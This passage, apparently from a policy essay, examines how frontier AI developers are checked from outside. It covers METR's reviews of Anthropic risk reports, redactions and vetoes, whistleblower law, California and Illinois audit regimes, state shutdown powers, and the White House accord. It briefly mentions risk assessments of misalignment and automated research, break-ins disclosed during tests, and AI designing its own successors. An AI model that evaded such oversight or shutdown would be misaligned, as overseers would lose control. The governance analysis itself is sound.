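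METR acknowledges that it mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies it assesses.

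A more serious weakness is that any company could leave METR's pilot, without public notice, at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished took part and then left, perhaps because it disliked its private report. Announcing the participants at the start would fix this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

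### When the invited reviewer disagrees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report tested METR's independence. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with that conclusion but said the report didn't adequately support it.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to discuss it. One of them never directly answered the question afterward, but Anthropic reported that no participant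 believed the model met the threshold. METR accepted that the risk was very low largely because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a field of research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how METR and Anthropic worked together. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered two versions on April 27. In the first, METR assessed the report as it stood, and in the second it took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the first to readers. Anthropic could have redacted passages or vetoed the review, but did neither.

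This is moderately good evidence that a reviewer invited by the company can stay independent. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed a veto. But METR agreed with the most important conclusion, which made its criticism easier to accept. One unused veto is also weak evidence of what a company would do if a reviewer found its model dangerous.

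In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic again had a veto and again removed nothing. They described their review as fairly lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's.

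Redaction increased along with access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

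Readers of such a review can't check its reasoning, so they have to trust the reviewer's judgment, but that is still better than trusting the developer alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The assessment, which Anthropic had invited, also led to an unwelcome ABC News headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

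### Checks that a developer cannot decline

METR can inspect only the companies that give it access. Developers can avoid some other checks by not volunteering, but not all of them. Some of these other checks are still proposals.

| Check | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach a developer that doesn't volunteer? |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's reviews** | Under way | No |
| **Whistleblower protection in SB 53** | In force | Yes, if a protected employee knows and speaks |
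| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | Signed | No, because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire one |
| **Illinois's yearly audits** | Begin in January 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| **California's November proposals** | Recommendations | Yes, if the legislature enacts them |
| **White House accord** | Auditors due by December 31 | No, only the six companies that signed |

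### Employees who know

Employees can reveal information that a company would never show a reviewer. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger. The draft that the California Assembly analyzed protected contractors as well as employees of large developers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that later amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

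The final law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't protect a product engineer who happens to learn that a report left out a failed test, or the staff of an outside testing company. The gap for outside testers matters because most of the break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests involving Irregular, whose employees were in a good position to notice problems. California's general whistleblower law may protect some of these people when they report a violation, but a dangerous practice may not violate any law.

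Suppose 20 people know that a developer has hidden a flaw, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it if the law protects them but won't report it otherwise. If the law protects all 20, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. If it protects only four, the chance is 19 percent. In the earlier example, the developer stopped gaining from secrecy when the chance of being reported reached 66 percent under California's fine and 6 percent under the EU's. Protecting all 20 people would therefore almost be enough to remove the gain under California's tiny fine, and protecting four would be enough under the EU's large one.

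A developer can lower these odds by telling fewer people about bad results, but this also makes it harder for its own staff to fix the problems. Whistleblowers also can't help much with tests that never took place, unless the developer promised those tests in its safety framework.

### Verifiers and auditors in California

California's legislature has considered requiring AI audits several times. One draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a July 1 hearing, no bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law in the state.

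Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had argued that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and that the few who existed had no common standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent.

SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to supply those rules. Under SB 813, as the committee described it, a commission due by July 2027 would write two kinds of standard for AI systems. A *minimum compliance standard* would test whether a system obeys state law, and an *advanced safety standard* whether it goes well beyond that. The state would designate especially capable auditors as *independent verification organizations*, which could apply the advanced standard. The commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent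 their findings or have conflicts of interest.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. The 2025 version summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* would also let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors through a state website. Newsom has since signed both bills, according to the Governor of California.

As far as these accounts show, neither law requires a frontier developer to submit to an audit. Under SB 813 as analyzed in July, failing to meet a commission standard would not by itself create liability. A developer with something to hide can therefore ignore the system. The system may still become useful if insurers or large customers start asking for a certificate, because a developer without one would then have to explain why.

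Illinois, by contrast, requires yearly audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for AI. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. Illinois auditors could use the standards from California's commission if they are finished by the time the audits begin, but the commission will have only about six months if it starts on the last permitted day.

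### California's November proposals

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations followed on November 18 and would have the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards for all AI developers. They would also require companies to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

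Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors without human input.

Under these proposals, a developer could no longer decline an audit, as it can under SB 813 and AB 1405. The state would also write the standard, which would reduce the advantage that developers now get from a vague framework. The power to stop a model would deter a large company far more than a $1 million fine. If a shutdown cost a developer $10 million a day in lost sales, five days would cost it $50 million, more than the $40 million it might save by hiding a flaw. But the proposal reserves this power for emergencies, and it shouldn't become a routine punishment for poor paperwork, because a shutdown would also hurt customers who depend on the model.

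The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so whether they are enacted depends on the legislature and the next governor. Ziosi and colleagues also expect California to need a stronger system for evaluating developers, but warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Requiring audits seems less likely to do this than prescribing safeguards, because auditors can change their methods as the technology changes.

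### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

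The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their auditors by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

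Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), so it doesn't apply to them. It does cover Google and Meta, whose break-ins reporters made public, and calls for them to accept an auditor before they know what the auditor will find. This is an advantage over voluntary disclosure after an incident, when a company already knows whether the news is bad. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and because the accord is voluntary, it carries no fine for a company that ignores or buries the findings.

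### Who pays the auditor, and who has the time

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. If a developer pays $2 million a year and a critical report raises the chance of losing its business by 40 percentage points, the report costs the auditor an average of $800,000 a year. If the auditor has five such clients and a state can suspend it for hiding a serious problem, a suspension would cost it $10 million a year. The auditor then does better by reporting honestly once the chance of suspension exceeds 8 percent. The power to suspend auditors may therefore encourage honest reporting more than SB 53's fines on developers do, provided someone occasionally checks the auditors' work.

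METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free computing credits for using them. It relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. But the pilot shows that it still depends on the companies for access. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois gives its auditors, would let a reviewer criticize a company without fear of losing access.

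Anthropic has proposed rules to keep evaluators independent, which the Assembly committee quotes. Evaluators would have no financial stake in the developer and would see its unredacted reports and most capable models. They would publish a review, also judging whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Government or pooled funding would pay them, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to accept what it already does, but the proposal would also remove the veto it held over METR's earlier reviews.

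The shortage of auditors is a better argument against auditing all AI systems than against auditing the frontier developers. METR took about seven weeks to review one section of one Anthropic report. At that pace, a team could review seven sections a year. Under the draft federal law published in June, large frontier developers would need an audit twice a year. If six developers each had four sections to check, they would need 48 reviews a year, which is work for about seven teams. That number is manageable, although full compliance audits would take longer and the developers compete for the same specialists.

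### Firms beyond a state's reach

Fines and compulsory audits have little effect on foreign developers that state laws can't reach. But reviewers can test these developers' models if the developers publish the weights. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. A government could pay for such tests to partly replace the missing model reports, and publish the results so that customers could compare these models with those from developers that do report.

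Testing a published model can't show what the developer knew about it, what happened during training, or which stronger models the developer's staff are using. Testing also happens only after the release. A foreign developer that withholds an incident report is therefore almost impossible to catch unless a victim notices the incident or an employee discloses it.
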